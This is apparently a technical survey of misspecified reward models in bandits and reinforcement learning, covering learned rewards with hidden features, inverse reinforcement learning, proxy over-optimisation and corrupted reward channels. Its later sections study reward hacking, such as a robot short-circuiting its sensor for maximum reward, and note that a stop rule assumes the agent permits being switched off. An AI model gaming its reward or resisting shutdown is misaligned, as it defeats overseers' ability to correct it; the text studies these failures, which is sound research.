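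Amortila and colleagues avoid this with disagreement-based regression. For each pair of predictors, the method compares squared errors only on cases where the two predictions differ by at least 3ε. It then selects the predictor with the best result in its worst comparison. In the example, the threshold is 0.15, so the method ignores the 99% of cases where the predictions differ by 0.05. On the remaining 1%, the second predictor has a clearly larger squared error. In general, with unlimited data, the selected predictor's mean squared error in use is at most 17ε² for any C, a root-mean-square error of about 4ε. With limited data, C still multiplies the statistical error.

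Substituting this regression for least squares in existing reinforcement learning algorithms removes the factor √C from their misfit terms. When the learner works from a fixed dataset in a discounted problem, the loss due to misfit falls from order ε√C/(1 − γ) to order ε/(1 − γ). For a learner that explores, with total rewards between 0 and 1, regret is of order

εHT + H√(CT)

up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the class of predictors. Here C is the coverability: some fixed distribution of data at each step exists such that no policy visits any state–action pair more than C times as often as that distribution does.

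The misfit term has no factor √d, which is consistent with the lower bound for bandits. In a bandit problem with K actions, any of which the model might rank first, the coverability is K, so the other term is of order √(KT) and the learner could do as well by ignoring the features. The method helps when there are far more states than C, which Amortila and colleagues say is true in many models of interest.

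They also show that whether the factor is avoidable depends on how coverage is measured. If the data only have to cover the directions of feature space, an error of order ε√C is unavoidable, where C now measures that weaker coverage. For a single action in a linear bandit problem, this measure is the action's leverage, which an optimal design keeps at or below d, so ε√C becomes the familiar ε√d. However, disagreement-based regression does not appear to be computationally tractable, because the comparison rule makes the optimisation neither smooth nor convex.

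### Small errors for good policies

The gap-adjusted condition also has a multi-step version. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues consider a process whose transition probabilities are only approximately linear. For every policy, they require the expected sum of the errors along an episode to be at most ρ times what the policy loses compared with the optimal one. The optimal policy loses nothing, so the model must be exact at every state and action it visits. If ρ is at most of order 1/(dH), their regret bound is of order √(d³H²T), with no term linear in T. The proof bounds the model error by a fraction of the regret, as in the bandit case.

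Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues describe this as the first result of its kind in reinforcement learning, and they note that the process as a whole could be far from linear. But the limit on ρ allows only small departures from linearity in states that some policy is likely to reach. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, no policy can lose more than H per episode, so even the worst policy may meet a total error of only about 1/d per episode, or 0.01 with 100 features. Larger errors can exist only in states that every policy is unlikely to reach.

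A positive minimal gap Δ can also stop regret from growing, as it does for bandits. *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an algorithm that tolerates a small misfit and has regret of order d³H⁵/Δ, regardless of the number of episodes. The misfit must be small because bandits are the case H = 1, and the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues for bandits rules out such a guarantee once ε is well above Δ/√d. The algorithm's regret bound is also very large. With 100 features, 10 steps and Δ = 0.1, it is 10¹², the most a learner could lose in 100 billion episodes.

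### Large errors that leave the policy optimal

In the 2024 version of their paper, Banerjee and Gopalan also extend the robust region idea to fitted Q-iteration. Let Θₕ be the set of weights that rank the optimal action first in every state at step h. They require the least-squares fit at step h to lie in Θₕ whenever the weights at step h+1 lie in Θₕ₊₁. Under this condition, if the fit at the last step ranks the optimal action first in every state, so do the fits at all earlier steps, however large their errors are.

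The data come from a fixed behaviour policy, so they do not shift as the learner's fit changes. The guarantee therefore concerns the policy that the learner ends up with and not its regret along the way. Banerjee and Gopalan further assume that the condition survives a change of up to δ in the frequency of each transition. With S states and A actions, the greedy policy is then optimal with probability at least 1 − p after

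ln(S²AH/p) / (2δ²)

episodes. For 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is about 92,000.

With linear features, the condition is far more restrictive than the robust region for bandits. Multiplying weights by a positive number does not change how they rank actions, so if Θₕ₊₁ contains some weights, it also contains those weights divided by a million. With these tiny weights, the targets at step h are almost entirely immediate rewards, and the fit must still rank the optimal action first. A problem therefore fails the condition if a fit to the immediate rewards alone would favour a wrong action, which is typical of problems that require giving up immediate reward for a later gain.

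The student's problem fails this condition because preparation lowers the reward at the first step and raises it only at the second. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. If the behaviour policy tries zero, one and four hours of preparation equally often and always takes the test, fitted Q-iteration predicts values of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.69 and correctly chooses four hours.

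## Learning a reward from human choices when a feature is missing

A bandit learner with the wrong model still observes the true reward of every action it takes. If the cook adds both lemon and sugar, she tastes a drink worth 0.9, whatever her model predicted. Epsilon-greedy needs such observations to escape plain water, and so does the fallback of estimating each action separately. An agent with a learned reward sees only human judgements, such as demonstrations, comparisons or ratings, and fits a reward function to them. This function then supplies the reward of every action the agent tries. If it undervalues "both", trying "both" returns the same low value, so exploration cannot correct the error. The agent can have zero regret under the learned reward and linear regret under the true one without observing its loss.

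*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) treats the true reward as unobserved and gives each type of feedback its own likelihood, a formula for how probable a judgement is if a given reward function is the true one.

### Fitting a linear reward to comparisons

For comparisons, the usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model. A person who compares actions i and j prefers i with probability

σ(μᵢ − μⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

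Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the use of this choice model for language models, where the prompt is the context and the response is the action. The features can come from the network's last layer, which produces 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. A simple reward model is a weighted sum of these features. Developers often train the whole network on the comparisons, so the features change along with the weights in the sum.

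Under a linear reward with fixed features, people prefer i to j with probability σ(θ·dᵢⱼ), where σ is the logistic function and dᵢⱼ = φᵢ − φⱼ. The learner fits the weights θ by maximum likelihood, which is logistic regression on the feature differences. A constant feature cancels out of every difference, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward.

To see what the weights converge to when the model is wrong, let qᵢⱼ be the share of comparisons between i and j, and Pᵢⱼ the actual frequency with which people prefer i. With unlimited data, the learner maximises

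Σ qᵢⱼ [Pᵢⱼ log σ(θ·dᵢⱼ) + (1 − Pᵢⱼ) log(1 − σ(θ·dᵢⱼ))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ qᵢⱼ (Pᵢⱼ − σ(θ·dᵢⱼ)) dᵢⱼ = 0

If some weights reproduce every Pᵢⱼ, every term is zero and the shares do not affect the solution. Otherwise, only the weighted sum is zero, and the solution depends on which pairs people compared.

Suppose people choose between pairs of the four drinks according to the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, and we fit a model that has weights only for lemon and sugar. If all six pairs are equally common, each weight is about 0.19 and the fitted model ranks "both" first. If nobody compares "both" with anything, each weight is −0.3 and plain water ranks first. The top drink switches from plain water to "both" when about 22% of the comparisons involve "both", assuming the three pairs with "both" are equally common and so are the three without.

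The idea of the robust region also applies here. Since σ is increasing, Pᵢⱼ − σ(θ·dᵢⱼ) has the same sign as the error in the reward difference, μᵢ − μⱼ − θ·dᵢⱼ, so it equals that error times some positive number. The learned weights therefore solve a weighted least-squares problem on the true reward differences, and any such solution is an average of exact fits. Suppose every exact fit to d comparisons with linearly independent feature differences ranks the best action first, where d is the number of features excluding the constant. Then the learned reward also ranks that action first, for any mix of comparisons that determines the weights.

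As with observed rewards, the condition holds if delivery speed is the only feature and customers always prefer faster delivery. It fails for the drinks, so their ranking depends on who chose the comparisons.

### A hidden feature that reverses a weight

The trouble with the drinks is a wrong functional form. A hidden feature can be harder to notice. In a constructed example, people rate written answers by x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is the amount of detail and x₂ the number of factual errors. The learner sees only x₁. In the rated answers, x₂ rises by 0.3 on average for each unit of x₁, so least squares gives x₁ a weight of

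1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4

This weight is correct for the rated answers. If the average number of errors is exactly 0.3x₁, the average rating is exactly linear in x₁, and the remaining effect of x₂ looks like disagreement among raters. A test for linearity would therefore not reveal the missing feature, and more ratings of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

Suppose an agent uses this reward and adds detail, with each unit introducing 0.8 errors. The true effect of each unit is then 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so five more units raise the learned reward by 2 but lower the true reward by 3. Adding detail lowers the true reward whenever it introduces more than 0.5 errors per unit.

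New ratings of the agent's own answers, which a bandit learner would collect automatically, would reveal the problem. If x₁ has the same average and spread in the old and new answers, the fitted weight becomes negative once new answers make up more than 40% of the data.

Least squares also treats ratings as measurements on an even scale. Baur and colleagues object that a rating conveys only order, so moving from 2 to 3 may not mean the same improvement as moving from 4 to 5. In their likelihood, the rating depends on which two thresholds the person's impression of quality falls between, and the thresholds need not be evenly spaced.

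When a reward is learned from comparisons, a hidden feature can also shrink the weight on a visible one. Take pairs of answers that differ by one unit of detail, where errors are the hidden feature. In half of the pairs, the more detailed answer has 1.3 more errors, and in the other half it has 0.7 fewer, an average of 0.3 more. The true reward differences are −1.6 and 2.4, averaging 0.4. People prefer the more detailed answer in 17% of the first group and 92% of the second, or 54% overall, which gives detail a learned weight of 0.17 instead of 0.4. The learned weight therefore depends on how much the hidden feature varies, as well as on how it relates to the visible one.

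### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behavior. A method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 searches for a policy whose feature totals match those of the demonstrations. The feature totals F(π) of a policy π are the expected discounted sum of the feature vectors φ it encounters, with discount factor γ. If the reward in each state is exactly θ·φ, the value of π is θ·F(π). If θ also has length at most 1 and the learner's feature totals are within distance δ of the teacher's, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that the learner's value is within δ of the teacher's, even if the learner hasn't identified θ.

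If the reward is linear only to within ε in each state, the misfit can change each policy's value by up to ε/(1 − γ), so the guarantee becomes

difference in value ≤ δ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the misfit adds at most 0.2. The bandit factor √d does not appear, because the learner copies a known policy and does not have to predict the reward of untried actions. But if a hidden feature changes the reward by 1 between two states that look identical to the learner, ε is at least 0.5 and the misfit term is at least 10. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of any two policies differ by at most 10, so the bound is then uninformative.

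Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, use a finer measure. They assume that the true reward is linear in features φ, with weights θ of length 1, but that the learner sees only Aφ for some matrix A. In the simplest case, A deletes some of the features. The teaching risk is the length of the part of θ that lies in directions invisible to the learner:

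τ = max of θ·v over vectors v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

If A deletes features, the teaching risk τ (written ρ by Haug and colleagues) is the square root of the sum of the deleted features' squared weights. For the reward x₁ − 2x₂, with its weight vector scaled to length 1, hiding x₂ gives a teaching risk of 0.89 and hiding x₁ gives 0.45.

Suppose the learner matches the teacher's visible feature totals to within δ. The true values of the two policies then differ by less than

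δ/s + τD

where D is the largest distance between the full feature totals of any two policies, and s is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to the invisible directions. If A deletes features, s = 1. More demonstrations can reduce δ, but they leave the second term unchanged.

One example has five cells in a row with rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, up to scaling. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. The learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell. An expert heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, earning an average of 0.75 per step. The mirror image of this policy heads left, earns an average of −0.75 and has the same visible feature totals, so a learner that matches the expert's totals perfectly may adopt either policy.

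A teacher who knows about this mismatch can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy. If she moves to the middle and alternates between it and the cell to its right, she earns 0.25 per step. The only other deterministic policy that matches her visible totals earns −0.25, which is better than −0.75.

Haug and colleagues also prove that if τ is positive and the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The result can fail in a finite decision process, where that set has corners. A policy at a corner is optimal for a range of rewards, so an expert can look optimal to a learner that lacks a relevant feature.

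Since demonstrations alone cannot close the gap, the teacher can also add features, for example by installing a sensor. If she could add any feature, she would supply θ·φ, the reward itself, so she is restricted to a fixed list. In each round she adds the feature that reduces τ most. In simulated grids with 100 true features, this worked much better than adding features at random. Choosing each feature by simulating how the learner would perform with it did slightly better, but that takes far longer and requires knowing the learner's algorithm. Learners often did well even with a high teaching risk, so the bound is loose on typical problems.

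### Missing features and superfluous ones

A designer who is unsure which features matter can leave some out or include too many. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares these two errors. In its model, a person orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. The person is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot fits linear weights to all past orders by maximum likelihood and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Each step is independent of the last, so this is a contextual bandit problem in which the robot never observes a reward.

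With the right ten features, the robot eventually earns more reward than one that always obeys, because its estimate averages out the person's mistakes. Extra features preserve this advantage in the long run, because the model can still represent the true reward by giving them zero weight. If features are missing, the robot may earn less than if it always obeyed. It also obeys less often than it would with the right features, whereas extra features make it obey more often. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. Assuming the wrong amount of human error does no harm here, because it rescales all the fitted weights without changing which action has the highest predicted reward.

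*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of misfit in a simulated building with eight zones. A leader agent sets the insulation and airflow, and a follower agent controls the heating and cooling according to its own reward. The leader does not know this reward, so it infers one from the follower's behaviour and uses it to predict how the follower will respond to changes. The table gives the leader's return (less negative is better) with one standard deviation.

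| Reward model | Leader's return |
| --- | --- |
| Correct features | −129.6 ± 0.9 |
| Products of two zones' temperatures missing | −129.5 ± 2.3 to −128.4 ± 1.7 |
| Three largest temperature weights fixed at their true values | −141.4 ± 2.5 |
| Three weights with little influence on behaviour fixed at wrong values | −129.9 ± 1.9 |
| Two superfluous features | −131.8 ± 1.6 |
| Five superfluous features | −130.9 ± 1.0 |
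| Follower's response ignored | −153.2 |

Missing and superfluous features made almost no difference. The differences of one or two points are hard to interpret, especially since Kusaka and colleagues report five runs per condition in the text but three in a caption. Only fixing weights at their true values hurt performance noticeably. Kusaka and colleagues attribute the drop to the restriction on which weights the leader can update, but the true weights may also have contributed because they make the reward very steep. A leader that knew the follower's true reward did worse still, with returns between −155.8 and −171.4 in the runs with missing products, which Kusaka and colleagues attribute to steep gradients.

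These results provide little evidence about rewards learned from people. The follower is a program that acts optimally by its own reward, and the leader observes its behaviour again after every change to the building. The leader also ignores combinations of features that hardly vary in the data, which is safe only while they continue to vary little. The leader uses the learned reward only to anticipate the follower, and its own objective is known and correct.

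### Detecting that no weights explain the human

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. A robot that fits weights to a single order will agree with that order if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action strictly better than the other two, so an order to take it suggests that a feature is missing. With only one feature, the best action must have either the largest or the smallest value of it.

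In the test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and fits separate weights to each. If the fitted weights too often fail to rank the ordered action first, the robot keeps obeying; otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulations, the robot with this test earned more reward than the original robot when features were missing and just as much when none were.

The test needs many actions and few features. With K actions and at least K − 1 features, some weights make any given action the best, unless the feature vectors are specially aligned. So when a person chooses between two responses with thousands of features, the model can explain any single choice.

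Many choices can reveal that a model predicts poorly, but a learner that only compares hypotheses with one another will overlook this. Suppose a robot considers weights of +1 and −1 on x₁, and a person makes 100 choices between options that differ by one unit of x₁. The person cares about something unrelated and picks the option with more x₁ in 55 cases. Each choice shifts the log-odds by 1 toward the weight it supports, so the net shift is 10, and a Bayesian robot that began undecided favours +1 by about 22,000 to 1. Yet if that weight were right, the person should have picked the option with more x₁ about 73 times, and 55 is roughly four standard deviations too low.

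*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) builds this second check into the learning method. The robot estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains the person's input, and this "situational confidence" determines how it uses the input. The method runs on a seven-joint robot arm that learns from demonstrated motions and from people pushing it while it works. In the example with 100 choices, the robot could estimate the size of the weight instead of assuming it is 1. The best estimate is 0.2, which makes the person's choices only slightly informative about x₁.

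Low confidence can mean that the person is careless or that a feature is missing. Repeated judgements of the same pairs can help distinguish these causes, because random mistakes average out and the effect of a missing feature does not. Among the four drinks, lemon against plain water and "both" against sugar have the same feature difference, so any linear model predicts the same preference for the two pairs. But people would prefer lemon to plain water 43% of the time and "both" to sugar 67% of the time. With 100 judgements of each pair, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 24 points is clear evidence of misfit. In the example with hidden factual errors, raters would have to judge the same two answers repeatedly, and the results could show that something is missing without identifying it.

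### When the judgements themselves mislead

Repetition removes only random mistakes. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, Gaikwad (2025) studies judgements that are systematically biased in a fraction α of contexts. The setting has two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is better in these "hard" contexts. Let γ be the average loss, over all contexts, from choosing the wrong action in every hard one. In the first world, people favour the better action in hard contexts with probability ½ + b, and in the second with probability ½ − b. Judgements elsewhere are coin flips. Gaikwad proves that after n queries, the loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

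(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4b · artanh(2b)

The exponential applies to the loss, not to the number of queries. To reduce the loss to η, the bound requires only

n ≥ log(γ/(4η)) / (ακ)

With α = 0.05, b = 0.1 and η equal to 1% of γ, that is about 790 queries. If the learner can tell which contexts are hard, Gaikwad's matching method takes a majority vote in those contexts and uses log(γ/η)/(2αb²) queries, or about 4,600. Neither formula implies an exponential number of queries.

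Both formulas assume that the learner's data differ between the two worlds, but in the setting as defined the data are the same. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. In the first world, A is better and people favour A with probability ½ + b. In the second, B is better and people favour B with probability ½ − b, so they again favour A with probability ½ + b. Gaikwad's proof compares how often people favour the better action in each world, but the learner's data show only how often people favour A, not which action is better.

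The lower bound is therefore true but much too weak. If the second world simply reverses the reward difference between A and B in hard contexts, any policy's losses in the two worlds sum to γ. The learner cannot use the judgements to distinguish the worlds, so its worst-case loss is at least γ/2 after any number of queries. The majority vote also fails, since it favours A in both worlds. Even a learner that knows which contexts are hard also needs to know the direction of the bias there.

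If people favoured the better action with probability ½ + b in both worlds, their judgements would be noisy but not biased, and the vote would work. With the original bias, the learner needs evidence from outside the judgements. A bandit learner can get this evidence by taking A and B in the hard contexts and comparing the rewards.

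## When optimising a misspecified learned reward gives a bad policy

Biased judgements are only one reason why an agent with a learned reward may end up with a bad policy. A more general argument starts from misspecification:

1. The reward model cannot express the true reward.
2. Optimisation favours actions whose reward the model overestimates.
3. Feedback does not correct the model's errors.
4. The agent therefore keeps losing true reward, and its regret grows linearly.

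Each of the three premises can fail. Even if they all hold, the loss may be zero, because an overestimated action can still be the best one.

### Whether the model can express the true reward

Rewards are almost never exactly linear in a fixed list of d features when there are many more than d actions, so linear reward models are usually misspecified. For language models, however, developers often train the reward model's features along with its weights. A large enough network can reproduce any finite list of rewards, so its uniform error ε can in principle be close to zero. The lower bounds for linear bandits assume that the features are fixed before the rewards are chosen, so they do not directly apply to these reward models.

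However, a model that can express the true reward may still learn a different one. Liu and colleagues' survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. It compares two answers to the question of who the South African president is. One is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer, which is more accurate but also longer and more cautious. A reward for any of these properties would explain the choice. If accuracy and length go together in most of the training data, a flexible network can fit the data almost as well by rewarding length as by rewarding accuracy.

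The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that the learned reward differs from the true one. This is true of practically every reward model, linear or neural, but it does not imply a loss. In the robust region, for example, linear fits can have very large errors and still rank the best action first.

### How much a given error can cost

Let r̂ᵢ be the learned reward of action i, and let E be the largest value of |r̂ᵢ − μᵢ| over all actions. For a linear model, E is at least ε, the error of the best possible fit. As with a bandit learner, an agent that takes the action with the highest learned reward loses at most 2E per decision. In the worst case, the learned reward is too low by E for the best action and too high by E for the chosen one. With the best uniform fit, the bound is 2ε. The 2E bound is tight. If the true rewards are 0.6 and 0.4 and the model predicts 0.5 for both,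 then E = 0.1 and the agent may lose 0.2.

Adding a constant to every r̂ᵢ leaves the choice unchanged, so one can use the constant that makes E smallest.

The argument does not use linearity, so the bound also applies to neural reward models. If the optimiser only finds an action whose learned reward is within ω of the highest, the bound becomes ω + 2E. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) separates these two sources of loss for policies that affect who becomes friends, such as classroom seating plans. A larger sample can improve the estimate of the model's own values, but it does not change how far those values are from the true ones.

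### Selection favours overestimated actions

The action with the highest learned reward tends to be one that the model overestimates, because an action can rank first either by having a high true reward or by having a large positive error.

Despite this, stronger optimisation can increase the true reward. Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an agent draws 100 candidates and takes the one with the highest learned reward, that candidate's true reward averages 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, the average rises to 2.7, although the learned reward overestimates the chosen candidate by an average of 2.7 and the best candidate would have averaged 3.9.

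The result changes if a few errors are very large. In a second constructed case, the learned reward is exact for all but one in 10,000 answers. These rare answers score 10 whatever their quality.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has a false score | Average learned reward of the chosen answer | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
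| 10,000 | 63% | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

As optimisation continues, the true reward can rise and then fall while the learned reward keeps rising. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) that found this pattern in reinforcement learning with a simplified reward model. Whether optimisation is harmful depends on how the errors are distributed among the highest-scoring actions, which the premise that the true reward lies outside the assumed features does not specify.

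### Why a low test error is not enough

The reward model in the table has an average squared error of only about 0.01 on randomly drawn answers. Developers who test it on a few thousand random answers may never see a false score.

A low test error does guarantee a good choice if the test data cover every action well enough. Suppose each action makes up at least a share p of the test data, and let x be the average absolute error. The loss from choosing action j instead of the best action k is at most |r̂_k − μ_k| + |r̂_j − μ_j|. These two errors contribute at least p times their sum to x, so

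loss ≤ x/p

With 1,000 equally common actions, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.0001. However small the average test error x is, the learned reward can still be 1 too high for an action that makes up a fraction of about x of the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can be enough to rank the worst action first.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected test error of the learned reward guarantees low regret in Markov decision processes. They also prove that, for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high. They find similar problems when a penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy.

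A better learning method cannot remove the difficulty in general. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner there is some true reward that forces regret of at least order √(C·m), where m is the model's misfit on a squared scale and C is large when the data cover the relevant choices poorly. With C = 100 and m = 0.0001, the bound is of order 0.1. The proof lets the number of contexts with misfit grow with the sample size, so it does not show that a fixed finite problem stays hard as more data are collected.

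In multi-step decisions, optimisation also changes how much time the agent spends in each state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a reward model that gives a little credit for reaching a state that is only useful for getting to the goal. In its main example, the goal yields a large reward M, after which the agent spends a long time in an ordinary state. The reward model credits the intermediate state with M/20. If a cycle took, say, 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal would earn about M/1,000 per step, while staying in the intermediate state would earn M/20 per step under the learned reward and nothing under the true one.

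### Omitted attributes that compete for resources

The table of candidate answers included false scores by assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason why optimisation would systematically reduce what a proxy leaves out. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes that people value, and the proxy depends on only some of them. True utility increases with every attribute, but a constraint limits how high they can all be at once. An agent can therefore usually raise the attributes in the proxy further by lowering the others.

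If optimising the proxy reward converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy score.

One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100. True utility is the sum of all four attributes, but the proxy includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality. The states in this table are constructed, on the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

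| State | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation improves the outcome at first, because revenue and engagement start out low. Past the balanced state, further gains in the proxy do more harm than good.

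The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a condition under which it can become arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. If it holds, then for any u, any increasing proxy and any omitted attribute, a low enough minimum for that attribute guarantees that optimisation eventually pushes utility down to u or below. The converse also holds. The condition means that moving far enough in any direction either violates the constraint or lowers utility below u. Diminishing returns or rising costs typically have this effect.

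Neth illustrates the mechanism with a simple calculation. There are two attributes, x and y, utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has x = y = 3.32, with utility 6.64. If the proxy is x and neither attribute can be negative, the agent ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, with utility 4.25. If y could fall to −10, the agent would lower it that far to raise x by another 0.07, and utility would be −5.7.

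This agrees with the bound of 2E. In the version without negative values, y varies between 0 and 4.25, so the best constant offset gives E = 2.12. The bound then allows a loss of up to 4.25, and the actual loss is 2.39. When y can fall without limit, E is unbounded. Unbounded loss therefore comes from unbounded error in the proxy, and a small uniform error would rule it out.

### Objections to the unbounded-loss result

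Neth points out that the theorem does not show that optimising a proxy makes the world worse, because the attributes may not be able to fall far enough. In the version with no negative values, an agent that starts at x = y = 2 raises utility from 4 to 4.25. The condition also excludes every utility function that has a lowest value. If utility cannot fall below some u, every state that satisfies the resource constraint has a utility of at least u, and the set of these states extends without limit towards low values of the attributes. The theorem therefore does not apply under the usual assumption in bandit theory that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

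The condition can also fail in more ordinary cases. If utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y, then maximising the proxy also maximises utility, however low x falls.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions that allow bounded utility. The weaker one requires that in every best feasible state, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, so it cannot reach a best state. The stronger one requires that for some omitted attribute, every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimisation then eventually leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing. In Neth's example, the stronger condition holds if the agent starts at x = y = 3, where utility is 6, but not if it starts at x = y = 2.

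These conditions concern the end of optimisation and don't determine how soon the damage begins. They also assume that an omitted attribute is valuable and competes with the proxy. When the omitted attributes improve along with those in the proxy, maximising the proxy may do no harm.

### Remedies in the same model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent keeps every omitted attribute constant, improving a suitably chosen proxy cannot lower utility. The proxy is the true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values, so the two are equal in every state the agent may reach. In practice, the agent would have to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed for it.

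Another remedy is to change the proxy during optimisation. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The original proxy is therefore right at first, but should change once all four attributes reach 5. If the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes and the agent never wastes resources, each small improvement in the proxy also improves utility. The agent must move slowly enough for people to update the proxy in time. If the agent might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case guarantee.

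Combining both ideas leads to the best feasible state. At each stage, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps the rest constant. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, even though they used a proxy because these are difficult to measure. A more modest rule is to stop the agent whenever people notice that things are getting worse. People then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but the rule does not guarantee reaching a good state, and it assumes that the agent allows people to switch it off.

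### When observed rewards cannot correct the error

All these remedies supply information about the true reward during optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) shows how little an agent can achieve without such information. The agent observes a reward in every state, but it may differ from the true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

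If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof takes rewards between 0 and 1, replaces each true reward r with 1 − r, and changes the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent then behaves identically in the original and modified worlds. Let X be its total true reward in the original world, and let M and m be the highest and lowest totals any policy could get there. Its regret is M − X in the original world and X − m in the modified one. These add up to M − m, the regret of the worst policy in either world, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

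Everitt and colleagues accept that real rewards are not arbitrarily corrupt, so they assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, that most states have a decent true reward, and that only a few are corrupt. Even under these strong assumptions, there are problems on which an agent that maximises observed reward has nearly the highest possible regret per round. The same is true of a Bayesian agent that tries to infer the true reward, for almost any prior. In the proof, at most two states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming a uniform bound on the difference between true and observed reward, but all their motivating examples violate it.

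The difficulty arises because the agent learns about a state's reward only from the signal it receives in that state. If a corrupt state gives a high reward signal, the agent never gets evidence that the signal is wrong. Human demonstrations, stories and careful evaluations can give the agent information about one state while it is in another, and Everitt and colleagues show that such data can sometimes solve the problem completely.

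An alternative is to choose at random from the highest-scoring options instead of taking the top one. This works if good options greatly outnumber falsely scored ones. In the constructed case with 10,000 candidate answers, a random choice from the top 1% has about a 1% chance of selecting a falsely scored answer. The random choice has an average true reward of 2.6, compared with 1.4 for the highest-scoring answer, and the average remains 2.6 with 100,000 candidates.

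### Repairing a reward with new comparisons

Developers can also ask people to judge what the optimised agent does. In the earlier example with hidden factual errors, these judgements reverse the misleading weight on detail once the data include enough new answers. Whether feedback corrects the error therefore depends on how developers train the system.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, build a method on such comparisons. It keeps a hand-written proxy and adds a learned correction:

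repaired reward = proxy + correction

In each round, the method trains a policy on the repaired reward, compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and updates the correction. If the original proxy ranked the two behaviours correctly, the training objective keeps the correction small. If it ranked them wrongly, the objective tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better one. This suits proxies that assign too much reward to some behaviour.

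A version of the method with extra exploration has a proven regret bound of order d√T if the transition probabilities are known. The bound assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the total reward of an episode is exactly linear in known features. The second assumption is realizability, so the bound does not apply if the reward depends on a feature missing from the model. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible returns and is about 22,000 if returns can be as large as 10.

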